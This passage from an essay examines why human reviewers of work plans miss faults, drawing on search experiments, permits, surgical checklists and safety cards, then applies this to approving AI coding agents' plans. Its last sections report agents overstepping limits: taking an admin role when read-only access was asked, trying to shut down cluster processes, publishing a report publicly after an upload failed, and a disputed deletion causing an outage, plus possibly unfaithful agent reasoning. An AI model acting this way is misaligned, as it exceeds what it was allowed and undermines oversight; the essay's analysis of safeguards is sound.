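| Tools among other objects | 30% (1% of displays had one) | 7% |
| Weapons in X-rays of bags | 46% (2% of bags had one) | 20% |
| Cancers in mammograms | 30% (normal screening work) | 12% |

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed a game in which players searched bags for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

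*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes in searchers when targets are rare. It separated sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity but made the criterion much stricter. Suppose an approver has some doubt about ten plans in 100 and strong doubt about three of them. If faults are common, the approver queries all ten, and if faults are rare, only the three. The approver is just as good at telling sound plans from faulty ones, but lets more of the faulty ones through. If this holds for plans, teaching approvers more about faults would help less than changing how often they expect to find one.

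The criterion shifted further when the searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think this is because most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An approver whose approved changes keep succeeding gets similar feedback.

There are other explanations for the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people do 1,420 searches each and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. The study relied on self-reports and did not manipulate attention, so it can't settle the cause. If mind wandering is the cause, shorter review sessions might help as much as anything. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable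 search*, found that many misses were hasty responses. Participants had seen the target but pressed the usual key, and they caught the mistake when allowed to correct their last answer. An approver who clicks "approve" out of habit might benefit from a minute to undo it.

#### Does this apply to reading a plan?

The direction of the effect probably carries over, but the size is uncertain. Some of the laboratory conditions resemble plan review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A written plan does too. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and the FCA's failure rate for major changes, 3.8%, is in that range.

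But the searchers usually worked alone and knew what they were looking for. An approver can ask the requester questions, but has to recognise a wrong target, a wrong method or a clash with other work without knowing which to expect. Some faults don't appear in the plan, however closely the approver reads it. So the 30% miss rate is a poor estimate for any real approval step. The planted errors in Mainz, of which teams missed nearly half, are a better guide for time-outs.

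The laboratory figures may also be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 results that met their criteria. They add that the effect may be smaller in workplaces that give little feedback than in laboratories that give it constantly.

#### Planting errors

Many of the obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed in the laboratory, including several listed in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Showing searchers which parts of the image they had not looked at did not help, and neither did splitting the image in half. Making people wait before they could answer did not remove the effect, though Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a delay reduced it. Video recording improved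 detection overall but did not reduce the effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that it helps to motivate people or to tell them falsely that they have missed targets. Approvers would soon stop trusting an employer who gave them false feedback.

The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether there was a target. It came back when a later study added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target. For a plan, the equivalent would be to ask "Which step is most likely to be wrong?" The later study suggests that the approver should then check that step against the live system or the original request, because a yes or no from memory would probably bring the effect back.

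The best-supported remedy is to plant targets so that they are less rare. The trained screeners in the 2013 study searched four sets of bags with few banned items and one set with many. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they did better on the set with many and kept some of the improvement when banned items became scarce again. Becker and colleagues instead scattered planted targets through the work. In their third experiment, 32 students searched for two different targets, each present in about 10% of the real images. The students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted images and 75.6% with them.

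However, the benefit was narrow. In another experiment, every planted image contained the same one of the two targets, and participants got better at finding only that target. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at items resembling the targets planted most often, and did not inspect more of each image. If a manager plants only wrong server names, approvers will therefore probably get better at noticing wrong server names but not other faults. Planted errors should cover all the kinds of fault that the review is supposed to catch, in changing proportions.

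Airports already use planted errors to manage screeners. Threat Image Projection inserts fictitious guns or explosives into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted a fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues say agencies have mainly used the system for training and monitoring, and that any direct improvement in detection would be a bonus.

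An IT department could copy this on a smaller scale. If a team reviews 400 plans a month, 8 of them faulty, adding 20 plans with planted faults would increase its work by 5% and raise the share of faulty plans from 2% to almost 7%. The team could also make a rough estimate of its catch rate. If it caught 12 of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so a monthly ranking of reviewers would mostly reflect chance. After a year, with 144 caught out of 240, the range would narrow to about 54% to 66%. Even then, the estimate would cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

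### Volume leaves seconds per plan

Overload damages a review because the reviewer has less time to notice anything, and people start to separate the paperwork from the job to keep up.

*Errors in visual search* reports that when targets are clearly visible, misses are almost entirely random, so the same person might well find the target on a second look. It concludes that these errors may be hard to reduce without more time and attention. A reviewer with 40 seconds per plan can't make up for the lack of time by being conscientious.

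The second appears in *Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022), a study of "Take 5" cards, which are short written risk assessments that workers complete at the place of work just before starting. On this site the card had 11 boxes to tick and a table for hazards and precautions. Workers approve their own work, so the card is a weaker check than a permit, but the study is unusually informative because the site switched the practice on and off. About 80 people worked there, 30 to 40 of them on a given day.

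| Phase | Rule | Cards completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, three months | Unclear, weakly enforced | About 100 a month |
| Intensive use, two weeks | Three per worker per day, with reminders and an incentive | 101 a day |
| Optional use | No reminders or rewards | 8.7 a day |
| No use | Cards banned | None reported |
| Optional use | No reminders or rewards | 11.0 a day |

If a card takes the five minutes that its name suggested to workers, 101 cards take more than eight hours. One older worker spent up to 30 minutes on a single card, with interruptions. Although workers had agreed to the rule of three cards a day and a researcher was on site, most filled the cards in before they reached the job, often several at a time. One showed the researcher a whole booklet he had already completed, and cards with future dates lay around the canteen. Someone who completes a card in the canteen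 can't take account of anything unusual about the site that day.

#### Sending only the risky work to a person

Besides spreading the work out or adding approvers, an organisation can reduce the number of plans that need a person's approval, as ITIL does with standard changes. This helps only if the plans that need approval are separated well enough from those that don't, and a simple calculation shows how well.

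Suppose an approver has two hours a day to review 100 plans, 3 of them faulty. That allows 72 seconds per plan, and we assume the approver catches 30% of faulty plans at that speed. If a rule sends the approver only the 15 riskiest plans, each gets eight minutes, and we assume the catch rate rises to 70%.

| Arrangement | Faulty plans that the approver sees | Caught per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approver reads all 100 | 3 | 0.9 |
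| Approver reads 15, good sorting | 2 | 1.4 |
| Approver reads 15, poor sorting | 1 | 0.7 |

With these figures, sorting is worthwhile if the 15 plans contain more than 43% of the faults (30 divided by 70). In the good-sorting case, it also raises the share of faulty plans among those the approver sees from 3% to 13%, which should make the approver more willing to object.

Nobody reads the other 85, so a bad rule can go unnoticed, as the risk algorithm at Rogers did. One safeguard is to send the approver two of the 85 each day, picked at random, which makes 500 plans in a year of 250 working days. If one faulty plan a day gets past the rule, about six of the 500 will be faulty, and the approver should catch about four. If the approver finds none all year, probably fewer than one a day is getting past the rule.

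### Each signer relies on the others

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of faults will together catch 84% if they work independently, because the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed. If the second reviewer sees the first signature, looks only briefly and catches 10% of what remains, the total is 64%. If each reviewer relaxes because the other is also checking, so that each catches 35%, the pair catches 58%, slightly less than the 60% one careful reviewer would catch.

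Studies of double-checking suggest that the weaker versions are common. In hospitals, a second nurse often checks a drug before the first one gives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses on children's wards. Where the rules required a double check, nearly all the checks were "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Independent checks were very rare, and the required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed earlier research and found too little evidence to say that two checkers are better than one.

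Results for image searches are mixed too. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. None of this shows that independent checks fail, because hospitals seldom carry them out.

On the construction site, one worker sometimes filled in the cards for a whole group, and the researcher never saw the others pay attention to what that person had written. At Optus, none of the three reviewers objected to the faulty procedure.

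A plausible remedy is to give each signer a separate question and hide the earlier answers until the signer has replied. One reviewer of a firewall rule could list the machines the rule admits, and another, working only from the request, could list the machines that ought to have access. Anyone could then spot a mismatch between the lists, which two signatures under "address range checked" would not reveal. The reviewers would be in much the same position as the anesthesiologists in Mainz, who spotted most of the errors their teams caught.

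### The approver sits far from the work

Approvers who are far from the work lack evidence about it, as when an operator signs for a valve without visiting it. They also can't see when the review has become a formality. Havinga and colleagues observed that the people who believed most in the Take 5 cards had jobs that involved demonstrating safety to others. These people saw the completed cards but not how workers filled them in.

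People who design a form can be just as remote. Aveling and colleagues found that the African hospital in their study had too few oxygen sensors for its operations. One surgeon or anesthetist there said that if the sensor were treated as essential, staff would have to turn patients away and some would die. Nurses often ticked boxes for things the hospital could not provide. If a form accepts only "yes", people with good reason to proceed will write "yes". The hospital needed either the equipment or a form with room for "not available, proceeding because...". Aveling and colleagues recommend resources and changes to clinical systems, and warn that without these the checklist can bring new risks.

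The usual remedy is to move the check closer to the work, as joint site visits and peer review try to do. The Take 5 cards show that this is not enough by itself. Workers were supposed to approve their own jobs on site, minutes before starting, but in practice they filled in the cards elsewhere, and a card about generic hazards gave someone at the site no new information. The visit has to produce something that can only come from the site, such as a pressure reading or a signature on the tag. Havinga and colleagues note that requiring a sign-off before each job would turn the card into a permit, and that plants avoid this for routine tasks because they would need many more supervisors.

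### Managers count completed forms

A manager who can't watch every review will look for something to count, and completed forms are the easiest to count. The construction site used completed cards as tickets in a monthly prize draw and gave another prize for the best card. Otherwise, managers rarely read the cards unless there had been an incident.

The cards did not improve the work in any way the researchers could detect. They never saw a worker change a plan while completing a card or just after. Workers did change plans for other reasons, such as a colleague's comment or a look at the site that showed they needed a different tool. They often skipped precautions they had listed and took others they had not. The researchers also counted signs of "heedfulness", such as testing equipment or acting as a lookout for a colleague, and found no difference between the phases.

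That last result is weaker than it sounds. The published scale grouped all counts above 50, so a rise from 60 to 150 would not show, and several of the signs counted, such as applying sunscreen or calling a colleague "mate", are weak evidence about hazards. The study also covered only one site over six months, with few novices. Rae had already helped develop the idea of safety clutter, described below, so he was not a neutral judge. The finding that the card didn't change plans is more convincing, because the researchers were looking for such changes and saw them happen for other reasons. The study gives strong reason to doubt the card as these workers used it, but it doesn't show that pausing before work is useless.

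It also explains why people kept filling in cards they thought were pointless. Workers saw the cards as protection against blame. During the ban, one crew filled them in anyway because the job was risky and new to them, and they wanted to "cover their ass". Investigators did look at the cards after accidents, and workers said it was common to complete or correct a card afterwards, sometimes rearranging the site to match. Workers reported no other cases of changing a worksite because of what was written on a card.

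Removing one form tended to shift effort to another. When the cards disappeared, some workers wrote more on their permits. When a separate trial cut back on written permits, managers told workers to take more care with the cards. Havinga and colleagues therefore argue even more strongly against using the cards in accident investigations than against the cards themselves. This advice seems sensible, but nobody has tested it, and an investigator or court may want the records anyway. Aveling and colleagues found that hospital staff had a similar fear that an honest checklist could expose them legally or professionally, and therefore made misleading records.

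#### Safety clutter

Researchers led by Drew Rae and David Provan named this accumulation "safety clutter" in 2018. Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* cites their definition, which covers procedures, documents, roles and activities done in the name of safety that do not make operational work safer. *What is safety clutter?*, the notes to a podcast episode about the paper, lists three tests for an activity: contribution, confidence and consensus. We take these to mean whether it makes work safer, how sure people are that it does, and whether they agree.

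The notes also list ways that clutter arises. One is duplication, as when a crew copies the hazards on its permit onto a card. Another is generalisation, where one form has to serve every task, so it covers protective equipment in general but leaves out the non-return valve. HSE similarly asks permit designers to balance routine safety information against the issues specific to the task.

Clutter grows because adding a check is easier than removing one. A researcher quoted in *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an article on the software vendor myosh's site, says that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding an activity. This makes sense for individual managers, who might be blamed for an accident after they remove a check but are unlikely to be blamed for wasting everyone's time. According to the same article, deliberate simplification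 often produces a more general form instead of less work.

The obvious remedy is to require the same evidence for keeping a check as for removing it. A manager could suspend the check on some sites for a month, as the construction project did, and see what changes. That is reasonable for a generic card, but not for the isolation of a chlorine line, where one failure could kill someone and a month without an accident would prove almost nothing.

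### Past success makes the work look safe

Rogers, Optus and Atlassian each had a run of successes shortly before the change that failed. These cases can't show how often success makes reviewers careless, since companies also have runs of successes before changes that go well.

Interviews give more direct evidence of this attitude. In all three hospitals that Aveling and colleagues studied, some staff thought the errors on the checklist would never happen where they worked. Yet one British hospital had had a wrong-site operation and the African hospital had performed major operations on the wrong patients, and even these events persuaded only some of the staff. On the construction site, workers said the cards were useful, but always for other people or other tasks. Experienced workers recommended them for novices, though they themselves had learned from mentors. Workers also suggested them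 for confined spaces, but the people working there did not find them helpful either. Havinga and colleagues call this the "Not for Me" effect.

One remedy, suggested by the Rogers case, is to rate a job's risk by what could go wrong and leave out its track record. Even when the method is the same each time, a long record is weak evidence that today's target is correct.

### Two programmes that trained whole surgical teams

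Two American programmes tried to improve the review as a whole rather than address a single cause, and the studies of both used a comparison group. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) studied hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Their programme required checklist-guided briefings and debriefings in the operating room, and consisted of two months of preparation, a one-day conference and a year of quarterly coaching interviews. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) compared South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme with the state's other hospitals.

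| Group | Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs, trained | 74 | 17 per 1,000 operations | 14 per 1,000 |
| Veterans Affairs, not yet trained | 34 | 15 per 1,000 | 14 per 1,000 |
| South Carolina, completed the programme | 14 | 3.38% (2010) | 2.84% (2013) |
| South Carolina, others | 44 | 3.50% (2010) | 3.71% (2013) |

The death rate fell 18% at the veterans' hospitals that received training and 7% at the others. But the trained hospitals started with a higher rate, and the two groups finished level. Hospitals were not assigned to the groups at random, and those with an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with training. Each extra quarter of training was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, which is evidence for a real effect.

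In South Carolina, the death rate in the comparison hospitals rose by 0.21 percentage points. If the participating hospitals' rate had risen by the same amount, it would have reached 3.59%. Their actual rate was about a fifth lower. The two groups had similar trends before the programme, which makes the comparison more credible. But the 14 participating hospitals chose to take part and were determined enough to finish, so they may also have been improving in other ways.

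These results are more encouraging than those from Ontario, where hospitals adopted a checklist under a reporting mandate and deaths hardly changed. We think the coaching probably matters, although neither study separates its effect from the checklist's. The veterans' programme required teams to talk before and after operations and repeatedly followed up on how this was going, so managers could learn more than they would have from a form.

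### A review that rarely refuses may still be useful

A board that approves everything, or a time-out that never stops an operation, may still be useful, because people may prepare better when they know that somebody will check. The better use of antibiotics that Haugen and colleagues found in Norway is some evidence of this, although the operations with a complete checklist may have been easier ones. The share of patients who received no antibiotics fell from 33.0% to 27.1%, and this did not require anyone to cancel an operation.

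Staff at the African hospital valued the checklist for catching common mistakes, such as forgotten antibiotics, while British staff tended to value it for preventing rare disasters. An anesthetist at the African hospital said that whenever staff did the checklist, they found they had missed something. This fits the search experiments. People have a reason to keep looking when they regularly find something, so it may be wise to list a few common faults alongside the rare catastrophic one.

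The Take 5 study doesn't count against this kind of benefit. It found that workers had usually planned unusual jobs well before they arrived on site. Hardly anyone read the cards, so workers had no reason to prepare for them, whereas someone who expects questions from a competent engineer with the power to refuse does have a reason.

A review can be useful even before the reviewer sees a plan, because requesters may prepare more carefully when they expect one. To test this, a department could take one class of low-risk changes and tell requesters at random, before they start writing, either that a person will review the plan or that it will only go through automated checks. Assessors who do not know which message each requester received would then grade the plans as submitted. Fewer faults in the first group would suggest that expecting a review improves preparation. If the groups do not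 differ, and the reviewers also miss planted errors and change nothing in the plans, the review is a formality. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting a fall in faulty plans from 10% to 5% would take about 450 plans in each group, which a large IT department could collect in a few months.

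## Which lessons carry over to approving an AI agent's plan?

Most of what the three trades have learned about rushed and distant approvers also applies to people who approve an agent's work, and the few direct studies, from 2025 and 2026, have similar findings. The two differences are that an agent may depart from a sound plan after a person has approved it, and that software changes are far easier to rehearse than work on a chlorine line or a knee operation.

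People approve an agent's work at two levels. In a plan approval, the person reads all the proposed steps before the agent starts. In a permission prompt, the agent pauses before a single action, such as running a command, and the person allows or refuses it. Most of the measurements concern permission prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about plan approvals.

| Point of comparison | Finding from the trades | For agents | Basis |
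| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of plans | Overloaded reviewers stop looking | Holds, probably more strongly | Evidence, but for single commands |
| Requester and approver | Approving one's own work is risky | Weakens for misunderstood requests, otherwise holds | Inference, plus one disputed incident |
| Approver's knowledge | Approvers far from the work miss faults | Holds | Evidence from one study of an old model |
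| Keeping to the plan | Most approved work goes as planned | Weakens | Evidence, partly from an old model |
| Speaking up | People notice a fault and stay silent | The usual reason fails, but the silence may remain | Mostly inference |
| Rehearsal | Costly, or impossible | Largely fails, in the agent's favor | Inference from how software works |

### More requests than anyone can read

Before August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked for permission by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, and users approve 97% of the prompts.

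An approval rate of 97% proves little, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore also measured a catch rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

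The fall from 17% to 5% fits the low-prevalence effect and the overload that HSE warns about in permit offices. But fatigue can't be the main explanation, because even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. The surgical teams in Mainz, who noticed 54% of planted errors, had several people listening and only one time-out per operation.

The 13.6% may not apply elsewhere. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing of theirs. Anthropic also published the figure to support replacing most prompts in its product with an automated check called auto mode. That check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

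The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them. Putting these testers after the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person might still be useful there, because the testers saw those 116 commands among dozens of routine ones and might have looked harder if they had seen only the doubtful cases.

Plans seem to get more attention than prompts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, against 3% of single requests. These rates don't show how well users catch bad plans, since a user may reject a sound plan after seeing it in writing and realizing that they wanted something else. But users who reject plans this often are evidently not clicking by habit. They can also give each plan more time because there are fewer of them. A developer who spends ten seconds on each of 200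 prompts a day uses 33 minutes, enough for more than six minutes on each of five plans.

Many users have dealt with the volume of approval requests themselves, but poorly. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Such rules resemble ITIL's standard changes, but many of them permit, for example, any Python program, which can do almost anything. A change manager would be unlikely to approve such a broad category as a standard change.

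IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, matches HSE's advice to keep permits for the jobs that need them. It asks organisations to define the points at which a person must approve, and suggests four kinds: high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as deleting data or making payments, unusual behaviour, and whatever limits the user sets. It also recommends tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they answer, which software can record easily. A low override rate may mean rubber-stamping, and a fast response may mean fatigue. But, as with a high approval rate, a low override rate could also mean that the agent's proposals were sound.

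### When the person who asks also allows

A person who sets an agent a goal and then approves its plan partly resembles an operator issuing a permit to himself, which the IET calls inherently less safe. One difference is that the agent wrote the plan, and the approver is reading it for the first time. The approver also knows exactly what the request meant, because he made it. At Atlassian, reviewers had to guess what another team's identifiers stood for, and that kind of misunderstanding should be easier to catch when the same person makes the request and approves the plan.

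The arrangement gives no protection when the requester is wrong. If a developer wrongly believes that nobody uses an old database and asks an agent to delete it, the plan will match the request and the developer will approve it. The developer also wants the job finished and may not know what other teams have planned for that evening. These are inferences from the trades, and no study seems to have compared self-approval with a second approver for agents.

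The best-known relevant incident involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025 a fault hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the system, causing a 13-hour outage. The Financial Times also said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that Amazon normally required.

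Amazon rejected this account in a statement that TechTarget dates to 20 February 2026. It blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, drew no customer inquiries, and could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorisation before any action and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. But the company confirmed it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

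The accounts disagree on whether to blame the agent, but they agree that one person had permissions that were too wide, which matters more here. The new rule also implies that a second person's check was not compulsory before. If Kiro did ask for authorisation, the engineer who had given it the job probably answered.

It is harder to tell how much the new rule changes because, as The Stack pointed out, Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who approves an engineer's access to a live system may never see what the agent plans to do there. That would be like letting a fitter into a refinery without asking which pipe he plans to open.

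Later reports are less certain. After several outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, in internal documents obtained by CNBC. Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements are false, but acknowledges one incident involving an AI tool, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

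A senior engineer's signature might not have helped in that incident. Someone who checked the advice against the same wiki could easily have found that they matched, just as the draped leg in Fresno matched the most recent form. The second approver needs a separate source of information as well as a higher rank.

### Approvers who could not do the job themselves

In the trades, the people who caught faults usually had some reason to know the facts, like the anesthesiologists in Mainz. An agent's user may have delegated the job because they can't do it themselves. IMDA's example is people who generate software by describing what they want but lack the expertise to review the code. It asks organisations to make sure approvers can evaluate what they approve.

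*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well ordinary users judge plans. The analysis covers 248 people, recruited online, who worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model by 2026 standards. Half of the participants could edit the agent's plan. The table covers the other half, who could not edit it and saw identical plans. Each range spans two groups, one that let the agent execute the plan alone and one that could correct it step by step.

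| Task | Plan as rated by the researchers | Participants who distrusted the plan | Correct final results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11% to 20% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 11% to 21% | 72% to 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3% to 10% | 42% to 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 3% to 6% | 89% to 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 13% to 16% | 91% to 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% to 23% |

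On average, about 13% of participants distrusted the flawed plans and about the same share distrusted the sound ones, so their distrust did not indicate whether a plan was good. Some of the misplaced trust is forgivable, since the credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw. The currency plan failed every time, yet at least 80% of participants trusted it. However, its flaw was technical. One step contained two transactions, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. The researchers had explained this rule in a tutorial, but people wouldn't think of it when they exchange money.

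Participants who could edit the currency plan raised its rating slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.35 out of 5, and 10% to 13% of them got the right result where nobody had before. But editing also lowered the ratings of the three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, 75% to 82% of results were correct when participants could edit, against 89% to 95% when they couldn't. IMDA suggests that for complex cases, letting a person edit the plan may be more productive than having them simply accept or reject it. That is probably right for an approver who knows the work. If the approver doesn't, editing adds a way for the review to introduce faults, which was a minor concern in the trades.

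He and colleagues think people trusted bad plans because the plans looked plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of the request. This may make agents' plans harder to judge than people's. A badly prepared engineer often leaves the rollback field empty or writes "tested, OK", which an experienced approver takes as a warning. An agent will fill in every field fluently whether or not it has the facts. Nobody seems to have tested this difference directly.

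Plain-language explanations are a common remedy, but they can leave out risks. In an example from IMDA's framework, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent explains a complicated command that copies a database into a compressed file named after the day's date. The explanation calls the command a read-only operation and says the original database will not change. That is true of the database, but if a file with the same name already exists from a backup made that morning, the command empties it before writing the new backup. A user who then mistypes the database password could lose the morning's backup. The approver needs to know what the command could overwrite as well as what it is for.

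### An approved plan may not be the plan that runs

In the FCA's data, 96% of major changes caused no incident, so an approved change usually did roughly what its requester intended. This was much less certain with the older agent. Of the 717 cases He and colleagues examined in which the plan had the top rating, 235 (33%) still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as a value. In almost all the others, it produced no valid action. A wrong detail is more dangerous because the action goes ahead, and it accounts for about 16% of all the cases with a top-rated plan.

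Current models would almost certainly do better on these simple tasks. But greater ability has not stopped agents from competently doing things that nobody allowed. Anthropic describes three actions that its automated check stopped inside the company. In one, somebody asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. The vendor chose these examples, and they don't show how often this happens.

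Asking a person to approve every step does not reliably prevent this either. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode is safer, because users choose their own mode and a model did the grading, but it is better evidence that manual approval lets some of these actions through.

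Departures from approved plans limit what plan review can achieve, even when the review is good. Take the earlier example of 100 plans, 5 of them faulty, with a reviewer who stops 3 of the faulty plans and, we assume, holds up no sound ones. Suppose the agent also does harm by departing from 4% of the 95 sound plans, which adds about 3.8 failures. There would be 8.8 failures without review and 5.8 with it. The reviewer catches 60% of the faulty plans but prevents only about a third of the failures.

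In a permit system, a locked valve protects the fitters even if somebody forgets the plan. This carries over well to AI agents, because a computer system can refuse an action whatever the agent intends. IMDA advises organisations to build limits into the tools, for instance by giving read-only access, instead of instructing the agent not to change anything. One of its case studies, on the Hong Kong company Terminal 3, describes something close to a permit to work for a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that states which employee records the agent may use, which expenses are eligible and the maximum total transfer. The authorisation covers only that cycle, and the hardware blocks and logs anything outside it. The framework doesn't report how often the blocks were needed or whether anything got past them.

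Software can remove the executor's discretion, which a plant can't do with a mechanic. If the approver sees the exact script and the system runs it unaltered, the agent can't depart from it. But a fixed script can't adapt when a step fails, and the ability to adapt is much of the reason for using an agent. A fixed script will also carry out a wrong plan exactly, as Atlassian's did 883 times. For jobs that need adapting, IOGP's rule against changing a permit in the field seems the better model, since an agent can submit a revised plan for approval in seconds.

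### Whether the agent stops to ask

A mechanic at the Ciniza refinery noticed that the valve looked open and told nobody. Trainee surgeons in Mainz caught few of the planted errors, perhaps because they depend on the surgeon. An agent has no career to protect and no reason to fear annoying a superior, so this explanation for silence does not apply to it. A company can also change the behaviour of all copies of an agent at once, whereas HSE has to encourage technicians one plant at a time.

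There is some evidence that agents raise questions. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post by ai-agent-economy and a weak source, reports that Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that Claude Code stops for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. The ratio doesn't show whether the questions came at the right moments. An agent could ask often about file names and never about the one deletion that mattered. To test this, a researcher would have to hide a problem in the task, such as a valve indicator that contradicts the lock, and see whether the agent mentions it.

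Agents may also stay silent because they treat an obstacle as something to work around. In the third incident Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A junior employee might have done that too, but most would first have told someone that the upload had failed. The automated check blocked the action and sent the question to the user.

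An agent's account of its own reasons is not good evidence either. IMDA warns that the written reasoning some models produce may not faithfully explain what they do. If an agent writes "I have confirmed that the backup is complete", the approver should treat that statement like the Ciniza operator's belief that the valve was closed, and ask for the output of the check.

Some users seem to rely more on watching than on approving. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises the autonomy study's finding that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often. Automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among the most experienced, while interruptions rise from about 5% to 9%. A person who knows the work may spot a problem more easily in the agent's actions than in its plan. But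 an interruption comes after the work has begun, so it cannot prevent a deletion that takes a second.

### Rehearsal costs little in software

For many software tasks, an agent can do a dry run, which reports what its commands would do without carrying them out. It can also list exactly which lines or records would change, and the system can save a copy of the old state to restore automatically. Surgeons can't test an incision on the patient first, and a plant can't open a chlorine pipe as a trial. This is the strongest argument in the agent's favor, because its approvers can see evidence that approvers in the trades often have to do without.

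Suppose a shop asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records, and the agent plans to delete any record that shares an email address with another. The plan sounds reasonable, but a dry run lists 1,200 records when the manager expected about 200, and the manager suspects that families share email addresses. If the fault is subtler and only 120 of the 1,200 are wrong, a manager who can recognise a wrong one has an 88% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 20. The manager can do both checks without understanding the commands.

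A rehearsal can also expose departures from the plan. If an agent strays in 10% of its runs, there is a 65% chance that it will stray at least once in ten rehearsals. The live run can still go differently, unless the system replays the commands from a successful rehearsal.

He and colleagues suggest having the agent complete a whole simulated run first, so that the person can look at the results before deciding whether to change the plan. They did not test this, but their data suggest it would help, since a simulated run would have shown that one of the two currency transactions was missing. Software can also check the present state easily, whereas a permit issuer has to walk to the valve. Before a command that could discard unsaved programming work, Anthropic's automated check now looks up whether there is any such work to lose.

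Rehearsal can miss serious errors, as it did before the Atlassian and AT&T outages. Atlassian's test system lacked the identifiers that mattered, and AT&T's laboratory tests did not reveal how the error would affect the wider network. An agent that prepares its own test copy could leave out the same things it overlooked in the plan. Reversal also has limits. Nobody can unsend an email or count on recovering a payment, and these are among the actions for which IMDA wants a person's approval.

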